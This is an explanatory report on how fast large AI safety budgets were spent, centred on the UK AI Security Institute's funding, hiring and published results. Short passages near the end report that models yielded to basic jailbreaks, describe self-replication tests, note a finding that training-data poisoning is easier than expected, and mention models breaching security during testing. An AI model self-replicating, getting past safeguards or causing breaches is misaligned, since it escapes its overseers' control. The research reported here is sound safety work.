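# Large AI safety budgets and how quickly they were spent

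## What does it mean to spend a safety budget?

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems can fail, mislead their users or help people do harm, and how to test for and prevent such failures. Between 2023 and 2026, governments, companies and philanthropies announced funds for this work ranging from $10 million to more than £100 million. The size of these funds is easier to establish than how quickly they paid for researchers and produced findings. The amounts a funder announces, sets aside for a year, promises to named projects and pays out often differ.

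Two of the four main programmes belong to governments. The larger began on 24 April 2023, when the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* promised start-up money for a Foundation Model Taskforce reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. That team became the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI). This report calls all of them "the UK institute". The American programme began on 1 November 2023, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the new body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but did not specify a budget. Congress provided its first money, up to $10 million, in March 2024, and in June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation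 (CAISI).

The other two programmes give grants. On 14 December 2023, OpenAI opened a $10 million fund with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Its *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million each. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced its own $10 million programme on 11 February 2025 in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*. It had already chosen the 27 projects to fund.

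### From the announcement to permission to spend

A headline figure is the sum a funder names when it announces a fund, and it often covers several years or several purposes. The UK government planned to spend its £100 million on public service procurement and on infrastructure for foundation models, the large systems that developers train on huge volumes of data and adapt to many tasks. The first public service pilots were due within six months. The plan included safety from the start, but it also covered national competitiveness and the use of AI in health care and teaching, so it is wrong to count the whole £100 million as a safety research budget.

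A government can also announce a programme before appointing the people who will run it. On 24 April 2023 the taskforce had no chair. Ministers promised to name one "later in the summer" and took advice from Matt Clifford in the meantime. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* later announced Hogarth's appointment.

A British department plans an allocation, the part of its budget meant for a given body in a given year. The House of Commons must then give legal permission to spend by approving the department's totals. MPs vote on Main Estimates in the summer and Supplementary Estimates towards the end of the financial year, and a Vote on Account prevents a gap in funding between years, according to the Scottish Fiscal Commission's *Supply Estimates*. Departments use Supplementary Estimates when they need more money than MPs first approved,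 or significantly less. They normally present these requests in February for approval in March, according to the UK Parliament's *Supplementary estimates*, so an allocation can change when its year is nearly over.

A body's outturn is what it actually spent, a figure available only afterwards. HM Treasury's *Public Expenditure Statistical Analyses 2025* (2025) separates outturn from estimates for the latest year and plans for later years. Even outturn figures need careful reading. In its memorandum on the 2025-26 Supplementary Estimates, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) planned £69.0 million of research and development spending by the UK institute (AISI), £3 million more than the initial allocation, and recorded none for the year before. The department explains that AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26". The institute had existed under other names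 since 2023, so the zero reflects an accounting boundary and doesn't show that the institute was inactive that year.

In the United States, Congress gives permission to spend through an appropriation, which makes money available by law for a fiscal year. A president's budget request is only a proposal. The Congressional Budget Office distinguishes between budget authority (what an agency may commit), obligations (binding commitments such as contracts) and outlays (the payments that settle them). If an agency doesn't commit money within the set period, typically one year or several, the money lapses. If Congress has not passed its regular appropriations bills by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, which typically keeps agencies going at the previous year's amounts. This is especially awkward for a body founded that year, because it has no previous amount to continue.

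The American institute ran into roughly this problem. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary, dates the announcement to 1 November 2023, one month into fiscal year 2024. On 5 January, four senators were still asking the appropriators for $10 million, according to Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024). The same four welcomed the money's inclusion in the spending bill on 7 March, in Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). President Biden signed the package that Saturday, as Ripon Advance reported, 129 days after the announcement. Even then the sum was a ceiling, since Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* describes it as "up to $10 million".

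### Hiring people and awarding grants

Once an institute has permission, it recruits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) puts the average US federal hire at 101 days, with 55 from the request to hire to the accepted offer and another 46 until the new employee starts. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports the same total for fiscal year 2024 from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, along with a new target of under 80 days. Both sources average across all federal jobs, so the total is at best a rough guide to how long it takes to hire a machine learning researcher.

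Outdated job descriptions, slow assessments, candidates who decline and ignorance of the rules all delay hiring. The Federation of American Scientists reports that 26% of hiring managers did not know about the hiring flexibilities open to them. Many agencies also paused recruitment for most of fiscal year 2025 because of a government-wide hiring freeze, according to OPM's *FY25 Federal Equal Opportunity Recruitment Program (FEORP) Annual Report*.

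A grant fund instead issues a call for proposals, waits for the deadline, reviews the proposals and makes awards, each of which is a decision to give a grant of a stated size to a named project. The deadline for OpenAI's fund was 18 February, 66 days after the launch, and OpenAI promised every applicant an answer within four weeks of that date (Aschenbrenner, 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants*). On this timetable, OpenAI would have made all its decisions within 94 days of announcing the fund, a week less than the US government takes on average to fill one post. Other calls take longer because reviewers are scarce or partners have to agree. The Alignment Project, a UK-led fund for outside researchers, launched in July 2025, and UK AISI announced the fund's first 60 grants by 20 February 2026, around seven months later.

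Some of this gap between institutes and grant funds comes from civil service procedure, but most of it would remain without any procedure. A grant commits money upfront for work that may last years, while an institute pays salaries month by month. At $100,000 to $2 million per grant, a committee can commit $10 million in five to 100 decisions. A £100 million institute whose staff cost £200,000 each per year needs 500 person-years of work to spend its budget, and it has to hire the staff first.

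A grant fund also leaves much of the recruiting to its grant recipients. A professor who wins an award may still need to find a doctoral student or an engineer. That search is slow, and because it happens inside a university, it doesn't appear in the fund's announcements.

### Paying the money out

Disbursement is the payment of awarded money, often in instalments over the life of a grant. When Schmidt Sciences stated later in 2025 that its programme had "already awarded more than $10 million", it was referring to money it had decided to give, some of which it may well not have paid yet. Such a delay would be normal, because a funder that pays in instalments can stop if a project fails, and a laboratory has little use for its third-year money at the start of a grant.

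The lag can be large even at a body that exists to fund research. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, had a chair by April 2023. Based on figures in DSIT's memorandum, it spent about £31 million on research and development in 2024-25 and planned to spend £183.7 million in 2025-26. The department attributes this sixfold rise to growing activity since ARIA's creation.

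Payments can also slip for more mundane reasons. A £95 million milestone payment on the Met Office's supercomputer moved from 2024-25 into 2025-26, which distorted the figures for both years. A fund can also lose its administrator. The Meridian Institute, which ran the industry-backed AI Safety Fund, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the companies' joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, took over management, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

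The three systems use different words for similar stages, and the words match only roughly:

| Stage | UK department | US agency | Grant fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money set aside or permitted | Allocation | Appropriation | The fund's own budget |
| Money committed | Contract | Obligation | Award |
| Money used | Outturn | Outlay | Disbursement |

The research starts after the money is paid. A new team needs computing power, access to the models it wants to study, and months to allow for failed experiments. Schmidt Sciences tried to shorten this stage by arranging for its grantees to get computing support from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models.

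### The arithmetic of a growing team

For an institute, one formula explains most of the early underspending:

yearly staff cost = average headcount × full cost per person

The average is over the whole year, so someone who joins in October counts as a quarter of a person in a calendar year. The full cost of each person includes much more than pay. To estimate the cost of the American institute's work, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, started with a salary of $195,200 and multiplied it by 1.8, the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at NIST, to get about $350,000 a person. It added 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the resulting total for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing, for a total of roughly $450,000. The think tank used the same salary for everyone, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of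 senior researchers.

Suppose a hypothetical institute has £100 million and plans to employ 50 people at a full cost of £200,000 each a year. It starts the year with no staff and hires at a steady rate, reaching 50 on the last day. Its average headcount is 25, so its staff cost for the year is 25 × £200,000 = £5 million. At the end of the year, 95% of the fund is unspent even though every hire arrived on schedule.

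In the second year, with all 50 staff employed all year, the institute spends £10 million, leaving 85% of the fund. At that rate the money lasts about ten and a half years in total. To spend it all on staff within three years, the institute would need to grow evenly to 200 people by the end of the first year and stay at that size for the next two.

A four-month wait for a director or a budget can cut first-year spending by more than half. Suppose the first recruit arrives four months late and the team then grows at the planned pace. It ends the year with 33 people instead of 50, a third fewer. The average headcount over the year falls by a larger proportion, to about 11, so spending drops from £5 million to £2.2 million.

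Computing is the main exception. An institute can commit tens of millions of pounds for hardware in one contract without hiring anybody. An organisation that spends quickly in its first year may well have bought machines or paid outsiders, so its total spending is a poor guide to how many people it has hired.

An organization with a small budget can instead run out of money before it runs out of candidates to hire. At $350,000 a person, the American institute's first $10 million would have paid for about 28 people for a full year, with nothing left for computing.

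### Measuring speed

Four measures allow a comparison between programmes as different as these.

- Time to first hire or first award runs from the public announcement to the first appointment or the first funded project. It is easy to find and easy to misread, since one chair is not a team. For the Schmidt Sciences programme it is zero days, because the selection happened before the announcement, out of public view.
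- Headcount against target is the number of staff in post on a given date, set beside the number the body had said it would have by then. The most telling version counts only technical staff, meaning researchers and engineers, and leaves out policy, operations and administration.
- Time to first published result runs from the announcement to the first paper, model evaluation or piece of software that outsiders can examine. It favours bodies that release small things early, and it misses work that an institute keeps confidential for security reasons.
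- Share of money spent is outturn or disbursement divided by the headline figure. It requires a published figure for actual spending, which many funders never release. A total of awards is no substitute, for the reasons above.

The money is meant for absorption, which is the turning of available money into staff, equipment and research that would not otherwise exist, and none of the four captures this. It is hard to tell what would have existed anyway. If a government institute hires a researcher away from a safety nonprofit, the institute's headcount grows but the field's does not. If a professor wins a grant for a project she would have run anyway on other funds, the money has been disbursed, but the gain is only what she does with the funds it frees up. The institute may still make better use of the researcher than the nonprofit did, by giving her access to secret information or unreleased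 models, but a spending total cannot show this.

Budget rules can also reward spending quickly for its own sake. An American agency whose money is about to lapse has a reason to commit it to something. British departments have more room to delay spending, and DSIT moved £34.3 million for rural mobile coverage into 2026-27 to match the pace of the work. It also shifted "headroom" found during 2025-26 to other research programmes "to maximise use of available resources". That may have been sensible, and it kept the department's total spending up, but a programme that is running late gains nothing when its unused money goes elsewhere.

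OpenAI required no experience in the field for its grants and said it was looking for people new to it. That makes a grant more likely to add a researcher to the field, but newcomers take longer to produce anything useful. Schmidt Sciences' first grantees, by contrast, included established professors with research groups, such as Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Arvind Narayanan. Researchers like them can start almost at once, but they are also the most likely to have found money elsewhere without the grant.

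## What happened to the UK's £100 million?

The £100 million that the UK government announced in April 2023 was start-up money, and the institute now has an annual budget of between £60 million and £69 million. Its planned budgets are easy to trace from 2025-26 onwards, but the two financial years before that, when it would have spent most of the £100 million, are much harder to trace.

| Financial year | Figure | Kind of figure |
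|---|---|---|
| From 2023-24 | £100 million, for no stated period | Headline figure |
| 2024-25 | Zero, because of an accounting boundary | Prior-year figure in DSIT's 2025-26 memorandum |
| 2025-26 | £66 million, later £69.0 million | Allocation |
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year (£240 million in total) | Allocation |
| Announced in October 2026 | £120 million extra | Headline figure |

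### What the money was for

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* described the sum as "initial start-up funding" and gave no period for spending it. The government used the word "initial" again when it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. The figure was therefore neither a yearly budget nor a total for the taskforce's lifetime. It comes to £100 million a year if spent in one year, but £33 million a year if spread over three, which would be about half of what the institute received in 2025-26.

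Ministers didn't set a separate budget for safety alongside infrastructure and public service procurement, so the announcement doesn't show what share of the £100 million was meant for the kind of research the institute does now.

The government modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and promised Hogarth's team "the same agility and delegated authority". The Vaccine Taskforce mainly bought vaccines, and a fund for infrastructure and procurement could have spent its money in much the same way, through a few large contracts. But the AI taskforce became a research institute that tests AI models, and it had to hire people first.

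Parliament votes money to departments year by year, so whatever the taskforce left unspent in March 2024 would not automatically have been available in April. Departments can carry some money over under a Treasury rule called Budget Exchange. In research spending plans published on 30 October, DSIT (2025) presented moving funds between years as part of a "new approach" to managing its budget, which suggests that it had done this less before. If the taskforce started slowly, some of the £100 million may have gone to other programmes or back to the Treasury without anyone announcing it.

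### The years without a figure

The institute's outturn for 2023-24 and 2024-25 would show what it spent. DSIT's memorandum for 2025-26 doesn't help, because its zero for the previous year reflects only an accounting boundary. In its allocations of 4 April, DSIT (2025) called the £66 million for 2025-26 "continued investment", so the department plainly did not think it was funding something new. The institute's earlier costs were probably included in a broader line of the department's spending.

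Parliamentary answers rule out a few of the places where those costs might be. In early 2026, Ian Murray, a minister at the department, answered several written questions about its spending in 2024-25. Murray (2026), in *Research and Science*, split £2,047.5 million of capital spending into nine items. (Capital spending in British budgets includes research funding, such as the £111.4 million for the Royal Society in the same list.) None of the nine is the institute, and they add up exactly to the total, so no spending is left unnamed. The same is true of the seven items that make up £458.2 million of capital spending on industrial strategy, which Murray (2026) listed two weeks later in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The institute could still be included in one of the named items, and "Research Base", at £113.7 million, is a vague enough label to cover it.

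Another of Murray's answers covers the department's day-to-day spending on modernising government. It includes £73.7 million under "Other". The institute's spending is unlikely to be in that sum, though its whole budget would fit, because the named items listed with it are the GOV.UK website, the OneLogin identity service and similar products. The answers leave out other parts of the department's budget. They narrow down where the institute's spending might be recorded, but they don't give a figure for it or show how much of the £100 million it used.

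A freedom of information request might settle the matter fairly quickly. In September 2024 the department took 18 days to answer one about the cost of the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to DSIT's *Cost of the AI Safety Summit* (2024). The summit was a separate event and its cost is no guide to the institute's, but the two requests would be similar, since both ask what the department spent on one named activity in a given period.

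The National Audit Office's *DSIT overview 2024-25* (2025) reports that the department spent £735.5 million less than its estimate that year, but this does not show whether the institute spent its full budget. The figure covers the whole department, whose largest funding body, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), alone spent £10.02 billion. Even if the institute had been given £66 million in 2024-25 and had spent none of it, that would explain only 9% of the underspend.

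### How much could the first year's pay have cost?

Even without a figure for actual spending, staff numbers give a rough ceiling on what the institute paid its researchers and engineers in its first year. The AI Security Institute reported "100+ technical staff" on its website in November 2026, three and a half years after the original announcement. Even if it had already reached 100 by the end of its first year, growing steadily from zero, it would have averaged 50 over that year. At an assumed full cost of £200,000 each, technical staff would have cost £10 million, a tenth of the headline figure.

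The real number was probably well below this. A team that reached 25 by the end of the year would have cost £2.5 million on the same assumption. The assumed cost per person could easily be wrong by half, but even at £300,000 each, the range would be only £3.75 million to £15 million. To spend £100 million in a year with an average of 50 technical staff, the institute would have had to spend £2 million on each.

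This estimate covers only technical pay, so the other £90 million or more did not necessarily go unspent. The institute also employed policy and operations staff. It could have paid contractors to build tests, and the original plan allowed for pilots in public services, which might have been expensive. But the estimate does show that hiring researchers cannot have used more than a small part of the £100 million in the first year, however well recruitment went.

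In later years, 100 technical staff at £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year, leaving £46 million of a £66 million budget for everything else, including grants to outside researchers. That budget is about £660,000 per technical employee. The staff figure is "100+", so the true headcount may be a fair bit higher and the budget per head lower, but technical pay is probably still less than half of what the institute spends.

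### From £66 million to £60 million

The £66 million for 2025-26 was a little under 0.5% of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget. In June 2025, the Treasury's Spending Review set departmental budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute, out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding AI in Britain.

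The £240 million was a cut in annual funding, though it might well have looked like a large increase beside the earlier £66 million, which covered only 2025-26. In October, DSIT published the yearly split, which was £60 million in each of the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. That is £6 million a year less than the 2025-26 allocation, or 9% in cash terms. DSIT later raised its plan for 2025-26 to £69.0 million, which makes the drop 13%.

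Inflation makes the cut larger, because the £60 million stays flat for four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029-30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025-26, which is 16% less than the institute's original allocation for that year. DSIT's overall research budget grows in real terms over the same period. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the department's plan, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU programmes have less cash in 2029-30 than in 2025-26. For the EU contribution, the department expects a refund mechanism to lower the bill and an old guarantee scheme to wind down. ARIA, the research funder whose spending rose sixfold in 2025-26, goes from £184 million to £400 million.

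DSIT's only explanation is a footnote saying that the funding "reflects planned activity to maintain current operations". This is hard to reconcile with a 9% cut, unless the 2025-26 budget included one-off costs or the department expected the institute to spend less than its allocation. The second explanation would fit a body that was still hiring, but the department later added £3 million to the 2025-26 plan, which makes it less likely. The department also warns that its figures are "a guide" and may not match actual spending, because it intends to move money from programmes that underspend to others. The institute could therefore lose part of its £60 million during the year if it hires more slowly than planned, or receive more if it hires faster.

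In November 2026, more than halfway through the first of the years budgeted at £60 million, the AI Security Institute's website still listed "£66m in funding per financial year and long-term resourcing commitments". Somebody had edited the page that year, because it mentions that Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, advises the government's AI Taskforce, which ministers created only in 2026. The editor may have updated the biographies and left the budget alone, or the institute may have received more than planned for 2026-27. DSIT's published allocation is the better evidence until final spending figures for that year appear.

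### A new department and another £120 million

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT. Under the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, responsibility for the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This returned the institute to a position close to its original one, as a taskforce reporting directly to the Prime Minister.

Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that peers asked how the change would affect funding. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warned that a reorganisation like this takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked ministers to make sure that the institute would not lose momentum. Ruth Anderson, answering for the government, confirmed that UKRI would keep its £9.22 billion research budget. She also confirmed the institute's new home, but Computer Weekly reports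 no budget figure for it. The UKRI figure exactly matches the one in DSIT's plan of October 2025, so the new government seems to have inherited that plan unchanged, probably including the institute's £60 million.

The budget changed in the autumn. On 24 October, four days before the annual Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, to fund testing of AI systems, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the Budget included the money. Its purpose is much narrower than in 2023, because all of the £120 million is for the institute's own field and none is for public service procurement.

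The timing suggests that the year's security incidents contributed to the decision to increase funding. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, described the announcement alongside incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused security breaches during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Pressure for more money also came from the trade association techUK, which had asked for a larger institute budget in its submission to the Treasury, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026).

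The Treasury did not say what period the £120 million would cover when it announced the sum, so the size of the annual increase is unclear. If the money is added to the £240 million and covers the same four years, the institute's budget will rise by half, to an average of £90 million a year. If the government spreads it over the last three of those years, the institute will have £100 million a year from 2027-28, as much each year as the total announced in 2023. Either increase would cancel the cut. An extra £40 million a year would also bring back the problem of the first year on a larger scale, since spending it all on staff would require 200 more employees at £200,000 each.

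The same Budget funds other AI security work that is easy to confuse with the institute's. techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security, including the institute's £120 million (29%). The rest includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical computer systems. Professional Security also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit's work is close to the institute's, but the unit is a separate body with its own budget.

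The move out of DSIT will probably make the institute's spending harder to follow. The institute got its own line in the department's plans only in 2025-26, and within 16 months the department no longer existed. Comparing actual spending in 2026-27 with the £60 million plan may require combining two departments' accounts. After the last change in how the institute was accounted for, a year of its spending appeared as zero.

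### Supercomputers on another budget

Neither the £100 million nor the later allocations include the institute's most expensive equipment. When ministers launched the taskforce in 2023, they had already set aside about £900 million for an "exascale" supercomputer, capable of a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computers for AI research. The government described the £100 million as additional to this and gave the taskforce a part in deciding how to invest the larger sum. The AI Security Institute now says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the two programmes.

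The institute can use machines in the AI Research Resource without paying for them out of its £66 million. In its 2025-26 allocations, DSIT put the resource in UKRI's part of the budget, within a £2.8 billion line for programmes that cut across the research councils. One of the machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025-26.

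Priority access puts the institute near the front of the queue for computers that other researchers also use, so the £1.5 billion should not be added to its budget. The value of the access depends on how much of the machines' time the institute uses. Suppose the hardware lasts five years, so that £1.5 billion buys £300 million of computing a year. Using 5% of that would be worth £15 million a year, a quarter of the institute's £60 million allocation, and using 1% would be worth £3 million. The institute's page gives no usage figure. The institute would need a lot of its own computing to train or modify a model, but tests of a company's unreleased model may run largely on the company's machines.

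Another part of government buys the computers that the institute uses for free, so the institute has more resources than its budget suggests. It probably also spends that budget more slowly as a result, because more of the money has to go on salaries, contractors and grants, and the pace of spending depends more on how fast it can recruit.

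## How quickly did the UK institute hire researchers and produce results?

The UK institute grew from one AI researcher in June 2023 to more than 30 in May 2024 and more than 100 in 2026. It published its first test results 13 months after ministers announced the £100 million. Hiring stayed fairly steady through changes of name and government, with the technical team growing by about two or three people a month between published counts.

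| Date | Technical staff | Average net growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | |
| 5 February 2024 | 23 | About 3 since June 2023 |
| 20 May 2024 | Over 30 | About 2 since February 2024 |
| 13 November 2024 | No count given | |
| 2025-26 | Over 100 | About 3 since May 2024 |

The growth figures are net, meaning people who joined minus people who left.

The starting figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), in which Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, wrote that the only AI researcher in the department when he arrived in June 2023 was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser to the Secretary of State. The figure of 14 comes from an undated ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. The minister called the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name the government dropped in early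 November 2023, so the answer most likely dates from September or October.

In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February. The institute's blog describes them as 23 "new" researchers since October, which would mean a team of 37 if the earlier 14 had stayed. A team of 37 in February is hard to reconcile with the figure of "over 30" for May, so 23 was probably the whole team.

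### The target for the end of 2024

In the same February report, Hogarth said he aimed to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The institute therefore had to add 27 to 37 people in just under 11 months, or 2.5 to 3.4 a month. It added about two a month up to May, and at that rate it would have ended 2024 with around 45.

Growth was faster after May 2024. DSIT reported more than 100 technical staff in its annual report for the year to March 2026, published that July. If the team grew steadily from 30 in May 2024 to 100 in either March or July 2026, it had between 50 and 53 people at the end of 2024, just enough to meet the target. But both "over 30" and "over 100" are minimums, and hiring may have sped up only in 2025, so this estimate is far from proof that the institute met the target.

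The institute's first anniversary, on 13 November 2024, was the obvious occasion to publish a staff count. *Our First Year*, by Oliver Ilott, then the director, and Jade Leung, then the chief technology officer, gave the number of models the institute had tested and the number of similar institutes abroad, but not the number of staff. If the institute had been comfortably ahead of a public target, Ilott and Leung would have had good reason to mention it, so the omission is weak evidence that it was behind.

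In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees", in an article republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Two months later the department counted more than 100 technical staff alone, so the newspaper probably used the number of technical staff as the total staff figure.

Based on the early counts, the institute had an average of about 16 technical staff between June 2023 and May 2024. At the £200,000 each assumed earlier, their pay for that year would have come to a little over £3 million, about 3% of the headline figure.

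Hogarth's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, rather than headcount. It rose 12%, from 150 in November 2023 to 168 in January 2024, while the number of researchers grew much faster, from 14 to 23, over roughly the same months. The difference seems to have arisen both because most of the new recruits were fairly junior and because experienced people left as others arrived.

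### Recruits and departures

Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring for the taskforce in July 2023. One potential recruit told them they might find some good people but would probably never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", who led the Scalable Alignment Team at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked on safety at OpenAI. Seven months later Irving joined as a research director.

Leung had joined from OpenAI in October 2023. *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024) lists her alongside Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who specialises in testing AI models for social harms, and notes that the taskforce had tripled its research capacity. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, arrived with Irving in February 2024 to lead work on AI's effects on society. Yarin Gal, an associate professor, was the third research director.

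The institute used these names to attract other researchers. In his February report, Hogarth invited researchers who would "love to work with" the four of them to apply, and Irving later wrote a post on why he had joined and why other technical people should. The institute paid less than private companies, but it could offer the chance to work with these people.

Some early recruits left within months. David Krueger, an assistant professor who had helped set up the taskforce, returned to academia and advocacy after six months. Chowdhury's role as a research director ended within about four months of its announcement. Hogarth said the institute and Chowdhury would find other ways to work together, partly so she could continue her other projects. techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024) described her exit as a notable loss and called hiring and retention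 crucial to the institute's reputation.

In February 2024, the institute was also still advertising for a head of engineering, senior research scientists and leaders for its cyber and safeguards teams, although it had already promised to test both cyber attacks and safeguards. It made up for some of the missing staff by working with outside organisations, doubling its network of partners to more than 20 in about three months. Pattern Labs, Fuzzy Labs and FutureHouse helped to build its tests.

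In May 2024 the institute announced an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wanted already lived. Hogarth said the office would help the institute work closely with its American counterpart and recruit "global talent". London attracted Americans as well. Xander Davies chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. He leads its red team, the researchers who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, and was 25 when the New York Times visited in 2026.

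### A year without a permanent director

The institute's leadership changed more in 2025 and 2026 than during its start-up period. In August 2025, its two most senior executives both took new jobs in government. Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI at DSIT, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. He continued to oversee the institute in that role. The Prime Minister took on Leung as his AI adviser, BusinessCloud reported.

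In October, the institute named Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, as interim director. Hersey (2025) reported the appointment on 24 October in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* and saw it as a further move away from safety and towards security and defence. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the institute as in transition.

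Beaumont stayed for about ten months. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Henry de Zoete became the permanent director and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. De Zoete had advised Rishi Sunak's government on AI and helped to set up the institute. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had worked at the institute from the beginning and had been deputy director, according to the AI Security Institute, although UKTN presented him as a newcomer. A month later, Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced Leung's return to a senior post at the institute.

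In November 2026, Summerfield was still a research director, alongside Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind researcher. The institute's website listed neither Irving nor Gal among its leaders, which suggests they had given up their leadership posts, but the list was short and may not have named every leader.

There is little evidence that the year without a permanent director did the institute much harm. Some of its best-known work appeared while Beaumont was in charge. The institute also credited him with guiding it "through rapid growth", but that is weaker evidence because employers usually praise departing leaders. A vacancy at the top probably matters less to an institute with established research teams than it would have in 2023, when one person's arrival could double the number of people able to hire.

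### The first results

The taskforce's earliest results were demonstrations at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, where it gave ten-minute presentations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. The summit took place only six months after the funding announcement, but the institute took much longer to publish work that outsiders could check.

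| Date | Result | Months since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Demonstrations at Bletchley Park | 6 |
| By 5 February 2024 | First tests of models before release | 9 |
| 21 April 2024 | Inspect, free software for testing models | 12 |
| 20 May 2024 | First published test results | 13 |
| 19 November 2024 | First published test of a named model before its release | 19 |
| 18 December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | 32 |
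| April 2026 | Cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview | 36 |

In February 2024, when the institute had about 23 researchers, Hogarth announced that it had begun testing models before their release, but he did not name any. The institute needed companies' cooperation for these tests and kept some of the more sensitive results confidential.

The institute published its first results in May, from tests it ran in April on five publicly available models. The researchers examined whether the models could help with cyber attacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether they could act on their own, and how well their safeguards held up. Some models could supply knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses, but they struggled in other areas. The safeguards were weak against even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

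Inspect has probably been the most useful of the early products to people outside government. The software lets a researcher set up a test once and run it on different models, which saves each laboratory from building its own system. The AI Security Institute dates Inspect's release to 21 April 2024, just under a year after the funding announcement. By November other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using it, and the institute added dozens of ready-made tests. A few good engineers can write software like this, so it suited a team with plenty of money and few staff.

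After the flurry of publications in May 2024, the blog has no new post until 23 August. British public bodies limit their announcements during election campaigns, so the general election on 4 July probably explains part of the gap.

By its first anniversary the institute had tested 16 models. In the next five weeks it published two joint reports with the American institute, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. These were the first pre-release tests of named models that it published. They came 19 and 20 months after the £100 million announcement, but only nine or ten months after Hogarth said this kind of testing was under way.

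### Bigger tests, and faster publication

The institute tested 16 models in its first year, and the department put the total at "more than 30" in July 2026. On those figures, the average fell from 1.3 models a month to about 0.8, even though the technical team had at least doubled. The total could be well above 30, so the actual fall may be smaller.

Another reason is that each test became more demanding. Early tests relied partly on asking models hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. By 2026 the institute was placing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) in simulated computer networks and measuring how far they could take an attack. Its researchers also found that agents solve harder tasks when given more computing power, so a test that uses too little can underestimate a model. Spending more on each test therefore makes the results more accurate without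 increasing the number of models tested.

The range of research widened too. In 2025 the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether AI systems could copy themselves without human help, and a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. It also found, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, that corrupting a model through its training data may be easier than researchers had believed. In December it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which used two years of tests to explain to general readers how the abilities of leading models were changing. Its blog lists 23 posts for 2024, 33 for 2025 and about 40 for the first ten months of 2026. These counts are a rough measure of output because they include partnership announcements as well as research, but they don't suggest a slowdown.

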